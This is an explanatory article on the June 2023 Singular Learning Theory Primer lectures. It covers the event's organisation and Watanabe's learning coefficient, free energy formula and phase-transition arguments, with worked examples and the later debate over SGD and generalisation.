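# The Singular Learning Theory Primer lectures of June 2023

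## The lecture week and the background it assumed

The Singular Learning Theory Primer was a week of introductory lectures held online from 19 to 23 June 2023. Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over about twenty years. It covers models in which many settings of the internal numbers, or parameters, produce the same predictions. Neural networks are such models, and several standard theorems of statistics fail for them. The Primer was the first half of the two-week Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, which continued in person in Berkeley, California. The summit was for researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people ask in a way that respects their preferences and ethical principles.

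The event's two announcements differ on its dates and venues. In *Singularities against the Singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the organisers gave the dates as 19 June to 2 July, with a "virtual" first week and a second week at the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, a notice of 17 June, Lin (2023) wrote that the event would end on 1 July and that the first week's tutorials would be streamed from the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute in Berkeley. The two accounts of the Primer are compatible, since lecturers can speak from a room to an online audience. Lin's abstract places the second week at the Rose Garden Inn, but the main text places it at Atlantis, at 2401 Piedmont Avenue. Registration was free. The organisers warned that accommodation for the second week might have run out, but they kept the remote option open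 to everyone.

The organisers wanted to familiarise alignment researchers with SLT, start collaborations, and develop tools from the theory. They expected it to yield tools because of a parallel with physics. In a solid, the shape of the energy landscape (the energy of each possible arrangement of the material) determines how the material behaves. SLT relates the shape of a network's loss landscape (its error at each setting of the parameters) to what the network computes. The organisers hoped in particular to detect phase transitions, which are sudden changes of structure, while a network trains. But Lin wrote that understanding the knowledge inside an AI system would not solve alignment on its own.

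The LessWrong post listed five speakers "and others", without matching them to lectures. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had come to the theory from algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Susan Wei had written a 2022 introduction to SLT with him and others, and Shaowei Lin had finished a doctoral thesis in the field in 2011. Jesse Hoogland had written introductory blog posts on SLT. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had asked Murfet what SLT might offer alignment. In *31*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Murfet told Filan (2024) that he had missed the first email and had originally answered that he did not think SLT was useful.

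### The programme

The organisers aimed the Primer at people with the equivalent of an undergraduate degree in a technical subject such as computer science, mathematics or physics. They promised lectures on thermodynamics, catastrophe theory, algebraic geometry and SLT, sessions on experiments, and introductions to alignment and mechanistic interpretability. In *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Carroll (2023) asked readers to know only basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus, and recommended the series as a companion to the Primer. The five posts in the series appeared between 15 and 24 June.

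The theory lectures ran in numbered strands. *Learn about SLT*, a reading list from the research organisation Timaeus, includes "SLT High 1: The Logic of Phase Transitions" and "SLT High 3: The Learning Coefficient". An "SLT Low" strand reached at least a fourth lecture, and a "Physics" strand at least a third. If the numbering has no gaps, there were at least ten lectures across the three strands. "High" and "Low" probably refer to the level of abstraction. High 1 covered how to reason with the theory's main formula, while Low 4 worked through the integral behind it, and Lin had promised both "conceptual and technical foundations" in the notice.

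Physics 3 was titled "Singularities and nonlinear dynamics" and lasted 80 minutes, according to the listing on *singular learning theory*, a video-repost page. The title suggests that this lecture introduced catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with sudden jumps under smoothly changing conditions. In a textbook example, a ball rests on a track whose height at position x is x³/3 − ax. For positive a, the track has a dip at x = √a where the ball can sit. As a shrinks, the dip gets shallower, and when a reaches zero, the dip vanishes and the ball rolls away, so a tiny change in a moves the ball a long way. At the moment of the jump, the track has zero curvature under the ball, so the resting point is no longer like the bottom of a bowl. Mathematicians call such points degenerate, and SLT is also about degenerate points.

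The repost page also lists "The Plan", at just under 22 minutes, and a keynote by Watanabe of about half an hour. "The Plan" may be the outline of a research agenda that Lin had promised for the first week. It is unclear which week the keynote belongs to. Carroll said the summit lectures ran to over 20 hours, but that total covers both weeks and so includes research talks as well as the Primer. One of these talks was probably *All you need is relative information* (Lin, 2023), whose abstract is dated 26 June.

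Anyone searching for the recordings will find the event under several names. In AXRP episode *38.2* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland called it the SLT for Alignment workshop, and Filan remembered a "summer school-type thing" where he had attended only the lectures. Timaeus' *Latest News* lists "The Primer" and "The 2023 Berkeley Conference" as separate entries, both dated 19 June 2023.

### Gerraty's talk on mechanistic interpretability

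The week covered topics besides theory. Ben Gerraty's slides for Wednesday 21 June, *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), present a field whose practitioners try to reverse-engineer a trained network from its weights, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer software. He built the talk on features and circuits, two notions he admitted were fuzzy. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, and a circuit is a set of neurons and weights that reliably performs one task. He told the audience that they would see an example of a circuit the next day, the "induction heads" that form in transformers (the networks behind language models). Evidently, then, 22 June had a session on induction heads.

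Much of the talk concerned superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions to hold them. Gerraty's explanation was that most features are sparse, meaning rarely present, so a network loses little by letting two of them share space if they seldom occur together. He worked with a toy model from the AI company Anthropic. It takes n features, squeezes them through a matrix W into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct them:

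f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Each feature is zero with probability s and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, with more weight on the more important features.

As s rises the model stores more features, and their directions settle into regular figures such as opposite pairs and pentagons. To measure how much of a dimension feature i gets, Gerraty used

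Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the column of W for that feature and Ŵᵢ is the same column scaled to length one. Two features of equal length in opposite directions get half a dimension each, and five in a regular pentagon get two fifths each. An opposite pair works as long as at most one of its features is present. Gerraty took features that are each present 25 percent of the time and put the good outcome at 50 percent and the bad one, both at once, at 6.25 percent. If the features are independent, the first figure should be 37.5 percent for exactly one being present, but sharing still pays.

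The toy model suited an SLT audience because it is small enough to analyse. With two features, one dimension and no bias term b, the expected loss has an exact formula, and which features the model stores can change abruptly as their sparsity or importance varies. Gerraty said there was a good chance the geometric figures were at least partly a product of the toy model. He and his colleagues still planned to use it as a test bed for SLT tools. The organisers had set aside the second week for going deeper into the mathematics behind the same model.

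### Priors, posteriors and evidence

The rest of the week needs some Bayesian vocabulary. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of the parameters. In a neural network, w is the full list of weights. The data come from a true distribution q(x), which the statistician does not know. The prior φ(w) states how plausible each parameter is before any data arrive. After n data points, which together form the dataset Dₙ, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

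p(w|Dₙ) = p(Dₙ|w) φ(w) / Zₙ, with Zₙ = ∫ p(Dₙ|w) φ(w) dw.

Parameters gain weight if they gave the data a high probability and lose weight otherwise. The normalising constant Zₙ, called the evidence, is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over its parameters according to the prior.

Because of this averaging, a model's evidence depends on how much of its parameter space fits the data, as well as on how good the best fit is. Suppose ten tosses of a coin give five heads in some particular order. A model of a fair coin gives that sequence a probability of 1/1024. A model that allows any bias between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, includes the fair coin, so it can fit the data equally well. But its evidence is only 1/2772, because most of the biases it allows fit badly.

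One more quantity compares the model with the truth. The Kullback-Leibler divergence

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x|w) ) dx

is zero where the model at w matches the true distribution exactly, and positive everywhere else. With n data points the posterior weight of a parameter is roughly proportional to e^(−nK(w)) φ(w). As n grows, the weight drains away from every place where K is not close to zero, and the shape of K near its lowest points decides what is left. This is what a Bayesian means by learning. Engineers train networks differently, by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a single setting of the weights in small steps. Watanabe's theorems concern the Bayesian process. Carroll described them as rigorously proven, and their consequences for modern deep learning as still speculative.

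### Regular and singular models

Textbook statistics mostly deals with regular models. When Filan asked, Murfet gave two conditions for a model to be regular. Different parameters must give different distributions, and any infinitesimal change in a parameter must change the distribution. Statisticians express the second condition by requiring the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to small parameter changes in each direction, to be invertible everywhere. If the truth lies in a regular model, K has a single zero and is bowl-shaped around it, and the posterior approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, that narrows as data accumulate. A model that breaks either condition is singular, and this Gaussian description of the posterior fails for it.

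Watanabe proved the main results for singular models in *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), a hard research monograph that also introduces the mathematics it needs from other fields. His *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018) focuses on Bayesian learning, includes exercises, and covers the case where no parameter matches the true distribution exactly.

The function f(x) = abx is enough to show the difference. Its parameters are a and b, but only their product affects the output, so (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1) all give f(x) = x. Add Gaussian noise of variance one to the output, let the inputs have a mean square of one, and call the true product c. Then

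K(a, b) = ½(ab − c)².

The Fisher information matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 for all a and b, so the model is singular everywhere.

How much this matters depends on c. If c = 1, the perfect parameters form the smooth curve ab = 1, and near that curve the product ab can replace a and b, giving an ordinary one-parameter model. If c = 0, the perfect parameters form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. K is then ½a²b², which has no quadratic part at the origin and so does not form a quadratic bowl in any direction. Changing either a or b alone from the origin keeps the fit perfect, but changing both at once does not. Filan described neural networks in much the same way, and Murfet mostly agreed, though he preferred the term "degeneracy" to "symmetry".

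The model abx is already a neural network, with one weight into a single neuron and one weight out. Real networks put a nonlinear function such as ReLU between the two, but the freedom remains, because multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output. That scaling alone makes every ReLU network singular. Murfet regarded it as a boring technicality because it is present across the whole parameter space. He was more interested in freedom that varies from one solution to another. For example, if a neuron's output weights are all zero, its input weights can take any value, so a solution with idle neurons can move in more directions without changing its behaviour.

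A commenter under Carroll's post thought that comparisons with the older theory were sometimes unfair to it, because VC theory, a classical account of generalisation, already depends on the number of behaviours a class of models can produce and not on its number of parameters. This is a valid objection to the claim that all classical theory counts parameters, but the commenter conceded that VC theory's predictions fail to explain how neural networks generalise. Carroll's own comparison was with regular models, where every parameter has the same complexity, equal to half the number of parameters. In a singular model the complexity can differ from one parameter to another, and the learning coefficient, the subject of High 3, measures it.

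## The lectures on the learning coefficient and how it is calculated

The reading list *Learn about SLT* makes High 3 optional and describes it only as a source of intuitions about the learning coefficient, λ. The usual intuition, and probably the lecture's, is about volume. Take all the parameters whose error K(w) is below a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be their share of the prior. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks too, and λ is the rate:

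V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases.

Suppose a model has one parameter w, with a uniform prior between −1 and 1. If K = w², the error is below ε whenever w is within √ε of zero, so V(ε) = ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If K = w⁴, the same reasoning gives V(ε) = ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. When ε = 0.0001, V(ε) is 1 percent of the prior in the first case and 10 percent in the second. The second function is flatter near zero, so more of the prior has low error and λ is smaller. In a regular model with d parameters, the region where the error is below ε is an ellipsoid. Its width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2.

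Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, relate this to information. Multiplying the tolerance by a factor c multiplies the volume by c^λ, so halving an already small error takes about λ more bits. For a regular model with ten parameters, λ is 5, so each halving takes five more bits. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, in the slides *Singular learning theory* (2024), suggests thinking of λ as half an effective parameter count.

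The model abx from the previous section is more interesting. When the true product is zero, K is proportional to a²b², and the constant of proportionality makes no difference to λ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses this function to show how a singular model gets more good parameters than its dimension suggests. If a and b each run from 0 to 1 with a uniform prior, the exact volume is

V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε).

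At ε = 0.0001 this is 5.6 percent of the square. For K = a² + b², which is zero only at the origin, it is 0.008 percent. Most of the difference comes from the lines of zeros rather than their crossing. Near a point on one line but away from the other, K is flat along the line and quadratic across it, so λ is 1/2 there as well. The crossing contributes the logarithm, so m = 2.

The word "singularity" is confusing here because it can describe either the set of zeros or the function K. The set of zeros, viewed as a shape, is singular only where the two lines cross, but K has zero slope at every zero, so every zero is a singularity of K. Leon Lang, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, asked about this under Carroll's posts and still found the terminology somewhat bad after getting an answer. Lang also worked through Carroll's formula for calculating λ from a ratio of volumes, got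 a different result, and later expressed thanks for a corrected version.

### From volume to evidence in Low 4

Lang also left the best written record of Low 4, a short note based entirely on the lecture's slide 14. The slide concerned the evidence when the number of data points n is large. It worked with the integral

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior. In a neural network w may have millions of components, and the zeros of K can form a complicated shape. The method in Lang's note gets around this by sorting parameters according to a single number t, the value of K. The density of states,

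v(t) = ∫ δ(t − K(w)) φ(w) dw,

measures how much prior weight sits at K(w) = t. The Dirac delta δ picks out those parameters. Adding up v(t) from 0 to ε gives back the volume V(ε).

Two different integrals of v(t) are useful. Multiplying by e^(−nt) and integrating over t is called a Laplace transform, and it gives Z(n), because each parameter contributes its prior weight times exp(−nK(w)). Multiplying by t^z instead is called a Mellin transform, and it gives the zeta function

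ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

where z is a complex number. Mathematicians can undo a Mellin transform. So the route is to calculate ζ, recover v from it, and take the Laplace transform of v to get Z(n). The detour helps because a power of a product is a product of powers, which often splits a hard integral into easy ones.

For K = a²b² on the unit square it splits completely:

ζ(z) = ∫₀¹ a^(2z) da × ∫₀¹ b^(2z) db = 1/(2z + 1)².

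The integrals converge only when the real part of z is above −1/2, but the formula on the right is defined everywhere except at z = −1/2, where it goes to infinity. Such a point is called a pole, and this one has order 2 because of the square. In general, the largest pole of ζ is at z = −λ and has order m. So here λ = 1/2 and m = 2, which agrees with the volume calculation.

To get back to v, one uses the fact that a term 1/(z + λ)^m in ζ corresponds, up to a constant, to a term t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) in v. Poles further to the left correspond to higher powers of t, which matter less and less as t approaches zero. In this example there is only one pole and the answer is exact: v(t) = ¼ t^(−1/2) log(1/t). The last step is the Laplace transform. Writing t as s/n brings a factor n^(−λ) and the powers of log n outside the integral, which leaves

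Z(n) ~ C n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

This is the volume formula with ε = 1/n, because the evidence integral is roughly the share of the prior on parameters whose error is below 1/n. Levine explains the penalty for regular models in the same way, by noting that the posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2), whose prior volume is about n^(−d/2).

### Resolving the singularities

The calculation was easy because a²b² is a product of powers. The function a² + b² is not, even though it belongs to a perfectly regular model, so it needs a change of coordinates first. Put a = u and b = uv. Then

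K = u²(1 + v²) and da db = |u| du dv.

The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it produces no pole. The remaining integral, of u^(2z+1) from u = 0 to 1, is 1/(2z + 2), which has a pole of order 1 at z = −1. Hence λ = 1 and m = 1, as expected for a regular model with two parameters. Geometers call this substitution a blow-up because it replaces the origin with a line of points, one for each direction v from which a path can approach it. Swapping the roles of a and b covers the vertical direction, which the first substitution misses.

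A theorem of the Japanese mathematician Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that some such change of coordinates exists for any K that is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point. This is the step Lin had in mind when announcing that a change of parameters would "resolve the singularities". Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives the general recipe. In the new coordinates, K is locally a product of powers u_j^(2k_j), and the prior, together with the stretching factor of the substitution, is a positive function times a product of powers |u_j|^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest value of

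(h_j + 1) / (2k_j)

over all coordinates and all the patches that cover the space. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that reach this minimum. For a² + b² the relevant coordinate has k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = 2/2 = 1.

The learning coefficient λ is less predictable for a small neural network in Watanabe (2012), *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. The network has three parameters and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. On one patch, Watanabe keeps a and b and replaces c with a new coordinate s, where c = ab(bs − 1). Then ab + c = ab²s, so K = a²b⁴(1 + s²), and the stretching factor is |ab²|. The coordinate a gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and b gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No other patch has a smaller value, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. A regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

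Some cases need no substitution. If K is a sum of two functions with separate parameters and separate priors, their learning coefficients add. If K is a product of two such functions, its learning coefficient is the smaller of the two. Since w² has λ = 1/2, these rules give 1 for a² + b² and 1/2 for a²b². For larger models, finding a full resolution is generally difficult. Lin's *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) develops computer algebra for the problem. Yamazaki and Watanabe's *Stochastic Complexity of Bayesian Networks* (2012) uses only a partial resolution. Any pole found this way gives an upper bound on λ, because the largest pole is at least as close to zero.

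Another viewer of the Low lectures, Wuschel Schulz (2024), went through the same transforms in *A short 'derivation' of Watanabe's Free Energy Formula* and wondered why the lecturer integrated from 0 to 1 instead of on both sides of the minimum. A commenter answered that the powers in K are even, so one can double the result. When Schulz objected that the prior need not be symmetric, the reply was that a positive prior affects only the constant C. That is right, but a prior that vanishes at the singularities does change λ. Watanabe gives the example of Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. With this prior, λ in a singular model is at least d/2.

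Taking minus the logarithm of Z(n) gives a penalty of λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, apart from a constant. At n = 1,000 this penalty is about 1.5 for a²b² and 6.9 for a² + b². The integrals over the unit square are about 0.124 and 0.0008. So when the best fits are equally good, the singular case, a²b², does far better.

### The randomness that slide 14 leaves out

All of this used K(w), which depends on the true distribution. Real data give a random version of it,

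K_n(w) = (1/n) Σ log( q(x_i) / p(x_i|w) ),

whose average over datasets is K(w). Lang wrote that the goal was to maximise the evidence averaged over all datasets, and that this averaging turns K_n into K. It does not. The quantity exp(−nK_n(w)) is a product of n ratios p(x_i|w)/q(x_i), and the expected value of each ratio is

∫ q(x) · p(x|w)/q(x) dx = ∫ p(x|w) dx = 1,

provided that q is positive wherever p is. The average is therefore 1 for every parameter and every n. Read literally, Lang's criterion would give all models the same score.

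A coin example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose the true coin is fair and a parameter gives heads a probability of 0.9. The ratio of the parameter's probability to the true one is 1.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails, which averages to 1. The geometric mean of the two ratios is exp(−K) = 0.6, so after ten tosses exp(−10K) is about 0.006. But the average of exp(−10K_10) stays at 1 because of rare datasets such as ten heads in a row, whose ratio is about 357. It is unclear whether the averaging was on the slide or Lang added it.

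The shortcut still works if one averages the logarithm of the evidence instead, as Yamazaki and Watanabe do. They use Jensen's inequality to show that −log Z(n), calculated with K, is an upper bound on the average of the random quantity −log ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw. Schulz justified the same replacement by appealing to large datasets. But a large n only makes K_n close to K, and the exponent contains nK_n, so the difference is multiplied by n.

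Watanabe keeps the randomness and controls its size. When the model can match the truth exactly, he writes

nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) ξ_n(w),

where ξ_n collects the fluctuations. At a perfect parameter, ξ_n is zero divided by zero, and near a singularity it has no clear limit. Resolution of singularities repairs this too. In the new coordinates the troublesome factor cancels, and ξ_n converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values follow bell curves. So the change of coordinates does two jobs in the theory, and slide 14, as Lang recorded it, needed only one of them.

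In the model abx with a true product of zero, the cancellation is visible without any change of coordinates. With Gaussian noise of variance one,

nK_n(a, b) = ½a²b² Σx_i² − ab Σx_i y_i.

The first sum grows like n, while the second has mean zero and a typical size of √n. The posterior concentrates where ab is about 1/√n, and both terms are of order one there. The noise therefore multiplies the evidence by a random factor that neither grows nor shrinks with n, so it doesn't change λ or m.

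### The free energy formula and older measures of complexity

With the randomness included, Watanabe's theorem gives the free energy, minus the logarithm of the evidence, as

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

Here L_n(w₀) is the average loss on the data at a best parameter w₀, and O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The first term measures accuracy and the next two measure complexity. The formula also describes the competition between phases when it is applied to separate regions of parameter space.

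The theorem requires K to be analytic and to limit the variation in the log ratio between the best parameter and any other. The second condition can fail when a singular model does not contain the truth. Pepin Lehalleur points out that ReLU networks break the first, because ReLU has a corner at zero. His practical solution is to pretend that everything is close enough to analytic, which he says seems to work well empirically.

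The formula's classical counterpart is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to choose between models:

BIC = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n,

where ŵ is the parameter that fits the data best. For regular models the two agree up to a bounded difference. For singular models the BIC usually penalises too much. At n = 1,000 it charges abx a penalty of 6.9 whatever the truth is. Watanabe's formula charges 1.5 if the true product is zero, and 3.5 if it is one, because the perfect parameters then form a smooth curve with λ = 1/2 and m = 1. In an example in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022), the BIC and Watanabe's formula likewise coincide in the regular case and differ in the singular one.

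λ is informative because it depends on the true distribution, but this also makes it hard to use, since nobody knows that distribution in practice. Watanabe therefore devised a criterion called WBIC, which averages the loss over a flattened posterior and matches the free energy to leading order without requiring λ. Later estimates of λ in trained networks build on WBIC.

The same coefficient determines how well a Bayesian predicts new data. The expected error on the next data point equals the increase in the average free energy when the number of data points goes from n to n + 1, so it is about λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or roughly λ/n. At n = 1,000 this is 0.0005 for a²b² and 0.001 for a² + b². A singular model with many parameters can therefore generalise well if its λ is small.

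A commenter under *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* cited VC theory against this contrast with parameter counting, and added that researchers had already proposed several other complexity measures. Carroll did not answer the commenter directly. His list, written for a reader who had asked for the classical story, compared λ with the BIC. That comparison is fair because both approximate the same free energy. A VC bound instead gives a guarantee that holds for any true distribution.

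The objection has some force for abx. Since only the product ab matters, we can treat the model as having one parameter and get λ = 1/2 by counting, missing only the log log term. But counting parameters this way can't produce the 3/4 of Watanabe's three-parameter network, because a regular model's λ is always a multiple of 1/2.

Minimum description length, another classical approach, measures complexity by how briefly a model lets one encode the data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends it to singular models. In a regular model, the leading term of the excess code length depends on the number of parameters d, not on the data distribution. In a singular model, λ replaces d/2 in this term, so the model may be much more compressible than its parameter count suggests.

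## The lecture on phase transitions and the dispute over what it explains

High 1, "The Logic of Phase Transitions", was about using the free energy formula. *Learn about SLT* lists the lecture first among its readings on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in networks during training.

The reasoning starts by cutting the parameter space into regions, or phases, each built around one kind of solution. The formula applies inside each region separately. The evidence for the whole model is the sum of the regions' contributions, and because these differ by exponential factors, the largest usually swamps the rest. So, approximately,

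F_n ≈ min [ nL + λ log n + c ],

where the minimum runs over the phases. L is the loss at the best parameter in the phase, λ is the learning coefficient there, and c collects the smaller terms, including the region's share of the prior.

In a constructed example, phase A has L = 0.10 and λ = 2, while phase B is more accurate but more complex, with L = 0.09 and λ = 10. Without c, the free energies at n = 1,000 are about 114 for A and 159 for B. The posterior odds are e to the power of the difference, so almost all the weight is on A. At n = 20,000, the free energies are about 2,020 for A and 1,899 for B, and almost all the weight is on B. The two free energies cross near n = 7,090, where B's advantage in accuracy, 0.01n, equals its extra complexity penalty, 8 log n.

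Simple, less accurate solutions come first because A's disadvantage in accuracy and B's disadvantage in complexity grow at different rates. Each new data point adds 0.01 to the first and about 8/n to the second. The second amount is larger until n = 800, so B falls further behind up to that point and then starts to catch up. The switch is fairly abrupt, with the odds going from ten to one for A to ten to one for B within about 520 data points. Its position is less certain because it depends on c. If c were larger by 5 for B, the switch would come about 560 data points later. If B had both the lower loss and the lower λ, it would be favoured from the start, apart from the effect of c.

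### Carroll's ReLU networks

Changing the true distribution can also change which phase the posterior prefers. Carroll did this, without varying the amount of data, in experiments that began as a master's thesis and reappeared in the companion posts of June 2023. In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll presents them as showing both first-order and second-order transitions in the posterior. In a first-order transition, the posterior's preferred phase changes, as in the example of A and B. In a second-order transition, two phases merge, or one appears or disappears. For instance, K = (w + s)²(w − s)⁴ has a zero at w = −s with λ = 1/2 and another at w = s with λ = 1/4. As s goes to 0, the two zeros merge and K becomes w⁶, whose zero has λ = 1/6.

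In the first experiment, the model and the true network each had two ReLU neurons. Carroll rotated the true network's weight vectors towards each other by an angle θ. At θ = π/2, about 1.57, they pointed the same way, so a single neuron could replace both. For each angle, Carroll drew 20,000 samples from the posterior in each of four runs. The posterior switched to the one-neuron solution at about θ = 1.26, well before that solution was exact. ReLU networks have no proper λ, but Watanabe has proved an upper bound on their free energy that depends on the number of parameters in the smallest network that can represent the true one. That number is nine for two neurons and five for one, so the posterior can favour the one-neuron solution even when its loss is somewhat higher.

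In the second experiment, three true weight vectors cancelled out, so a model with all three reversed computed the same function. Carroll then stretched one of them. The reversed solution never had the higher posterior probability, even when it was an exact fit, and it vanished when the stretched vector was about twice its original length. Carroll counted this as a second-order transition.

The first result supports the argument of High 1 better than the second does. Carroll suspected that the two orientations had the same λ and differed only in the smaller terms. If so, the formula's leading terms could not have predicted which orientation would be preferred. In both experiments Carroll identified the phases by where the samples fell, not by measuring free energies. The prior may also have helped the one-neuron solution, since it favoured small weights. Carroll found the same behaviour with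 a flatter prior, but the sampling was unstable with that prior.

### Polygons in the toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues, including Murfet and Wei, set a harder test in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), because they calculated the transition from the formula. They used the toy model from Gerraty's talk, with six features, two hidden dimensions and only one feature present at a time. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and the loss has critical points where the arrows form regular polygons. When the arrows form a pentagon, the model represents only five of the six features.

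| Solution | λ | Loss L |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, with a positive bias for the unused feature | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Going from the pentagon to the hexagon fixes three free parameters, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias, which raises λ by 3/2. Chen and colleagues predicted that the posterior would move from pentagon to hexagon at about n = 600. They then sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size and saw the change between 600 and 700.

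The agreement is good, but λ and L do not account for all of it. With only the two leading terms, the values in the table give a crossing near n = 445, or near 1,010 if the squared error is halved, as it is in the model's likelihood. The rest must come from the constant term, c. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet said that this term was not negligible at these sample sizes. Below n = 400, Chen and colleagues had trouble telling the polygons apart in the samples, and they advised against drawing strong conclusions from the match there.

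They also trained the same model with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square to make several transitions likely. The loss plateaued and then dropped, and the plateaus matched the resting points they had already classified. The estimated λ rose with each drop in loss, a pattern they called "opposing staircases". A further 400 runs, starting from samples of the posterior at n = 100, showed the same general pattern.

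But SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, the clearest transition in the posterior. Some of its paths went from the pentagon to the version with a positive bias. That solution has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss, so to leading order the posterior never favors it over the hexagon. Chen and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of transition need not be related. SGD may miss a transition in the posterior because a high barrier separates the two phases or because they are far apart. They proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever SGD moves from one phase to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two.

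### Sample size and training time

Nothing in the free energy formula corresponds to training time, as Carroll said in the companion posts. He wrote that the nearest quantity is n, the number of training samples, but that the two are not equivalent and how to relate them is a fundamental open question. The posterior changes shape as n grows, whereas SGD on a fixed dataset moves a single point across a landscape that doesn't change.

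Lang asked whether modern practice narrows the gap, since transformers often see each training example only once. Carroll broadly agreed and thought this could be a useful simplifying assumption. In single-pass training, the number of steps and the number of examples rise together, but seeing each example once doesn't help SGD cross a barrier.

Murfet was as cautious as Carroll. He told AXRP that carrying predictions over from Bayesian learning to SGD was "not a theoretically justified step", though one could make the prediction and test it. He expected such predictions to work best when training could reach either of two similar solutions, one simpler and one more accurate. If the solutions are far apart, the outcome depends on the whole training path. He also thought the question of whether the step was justified would come to seem academic if λ kept tracking the structure inside networks,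 because λ describes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, whatever procedure found those weights.

Researchers have since addressed the gap in several ways. Levine cites a result by Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. This makes the resemblance between SGD and Bayesian learning less surprising, but an approximation can still miss a particular transition. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) models SGD's long-run behavior as diffusion through a porous medium, where the learning coefficient describes the pores, and reports supporting experiments.

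The most precise result is in Larsson (2026), *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, which studies gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction. At a small learning rate, the parameters stay close to the set where the loss is zero, and Larsson examines where on that set they go. For the loss a²b², the set is the pair of crossing lines from the earlier sections, and the valley around each line widens towards the crossing. Larsson's heuristic calculation gives a point at distance a from the crossing an average pull of 1/a towards it. The point eventually reaches the crossing and stays there. For the loss a⁴b², the point moves from the line with λ = 1/2 to the line with λ = 1/4 and then wanders along that line.

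For a general analytic loss, Larsson proves that the mathematical objects describing this motion converge, after rescaling, to ones with the same bias towards lower λ. No one has yet proved that the random paths themselves converge. The theorem does not cover the noise in real SGD, which varies with position and direction, and it uses the loss on a fixed dataset rather than the average loss in Watanabe's theory. It also concerns solutions that fit equally well, among which λ should fall during training, whereas in the opposing staircases λ rises because the loss is falling.

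Rising λ has also been observed outside supervised learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards. They trained an agent to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed straight for the corner region, and finally went directly to the cheese. At each change, its shortfall in reward dropped and its estimated λ jumped. However, the theorem covers an idealised posterior, and in November 2026 Elliott and colleagues still called the link between Bayesian transitions and stages of SGD training conjectural.

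Other researchers avoid assuming that SGD follows the posterior from one phase to the next. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) gives each point on the training path its own small Bayesian model, with a bell-shaped prior centred on the current weights. This allows Bayesian measurements of a network trained by SGD.

### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023), who had attended the June workshop, disputed the larger claim that SLT explains why neural networks generalise. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of handwritten digits and do well on new ones. Redundant parameters can't be the whole explanation, because such a network can often fit random labels too. It must somehow favour simple functions. According to Skalse, SLT does not explain this, because a low λ need not mean a simple function.

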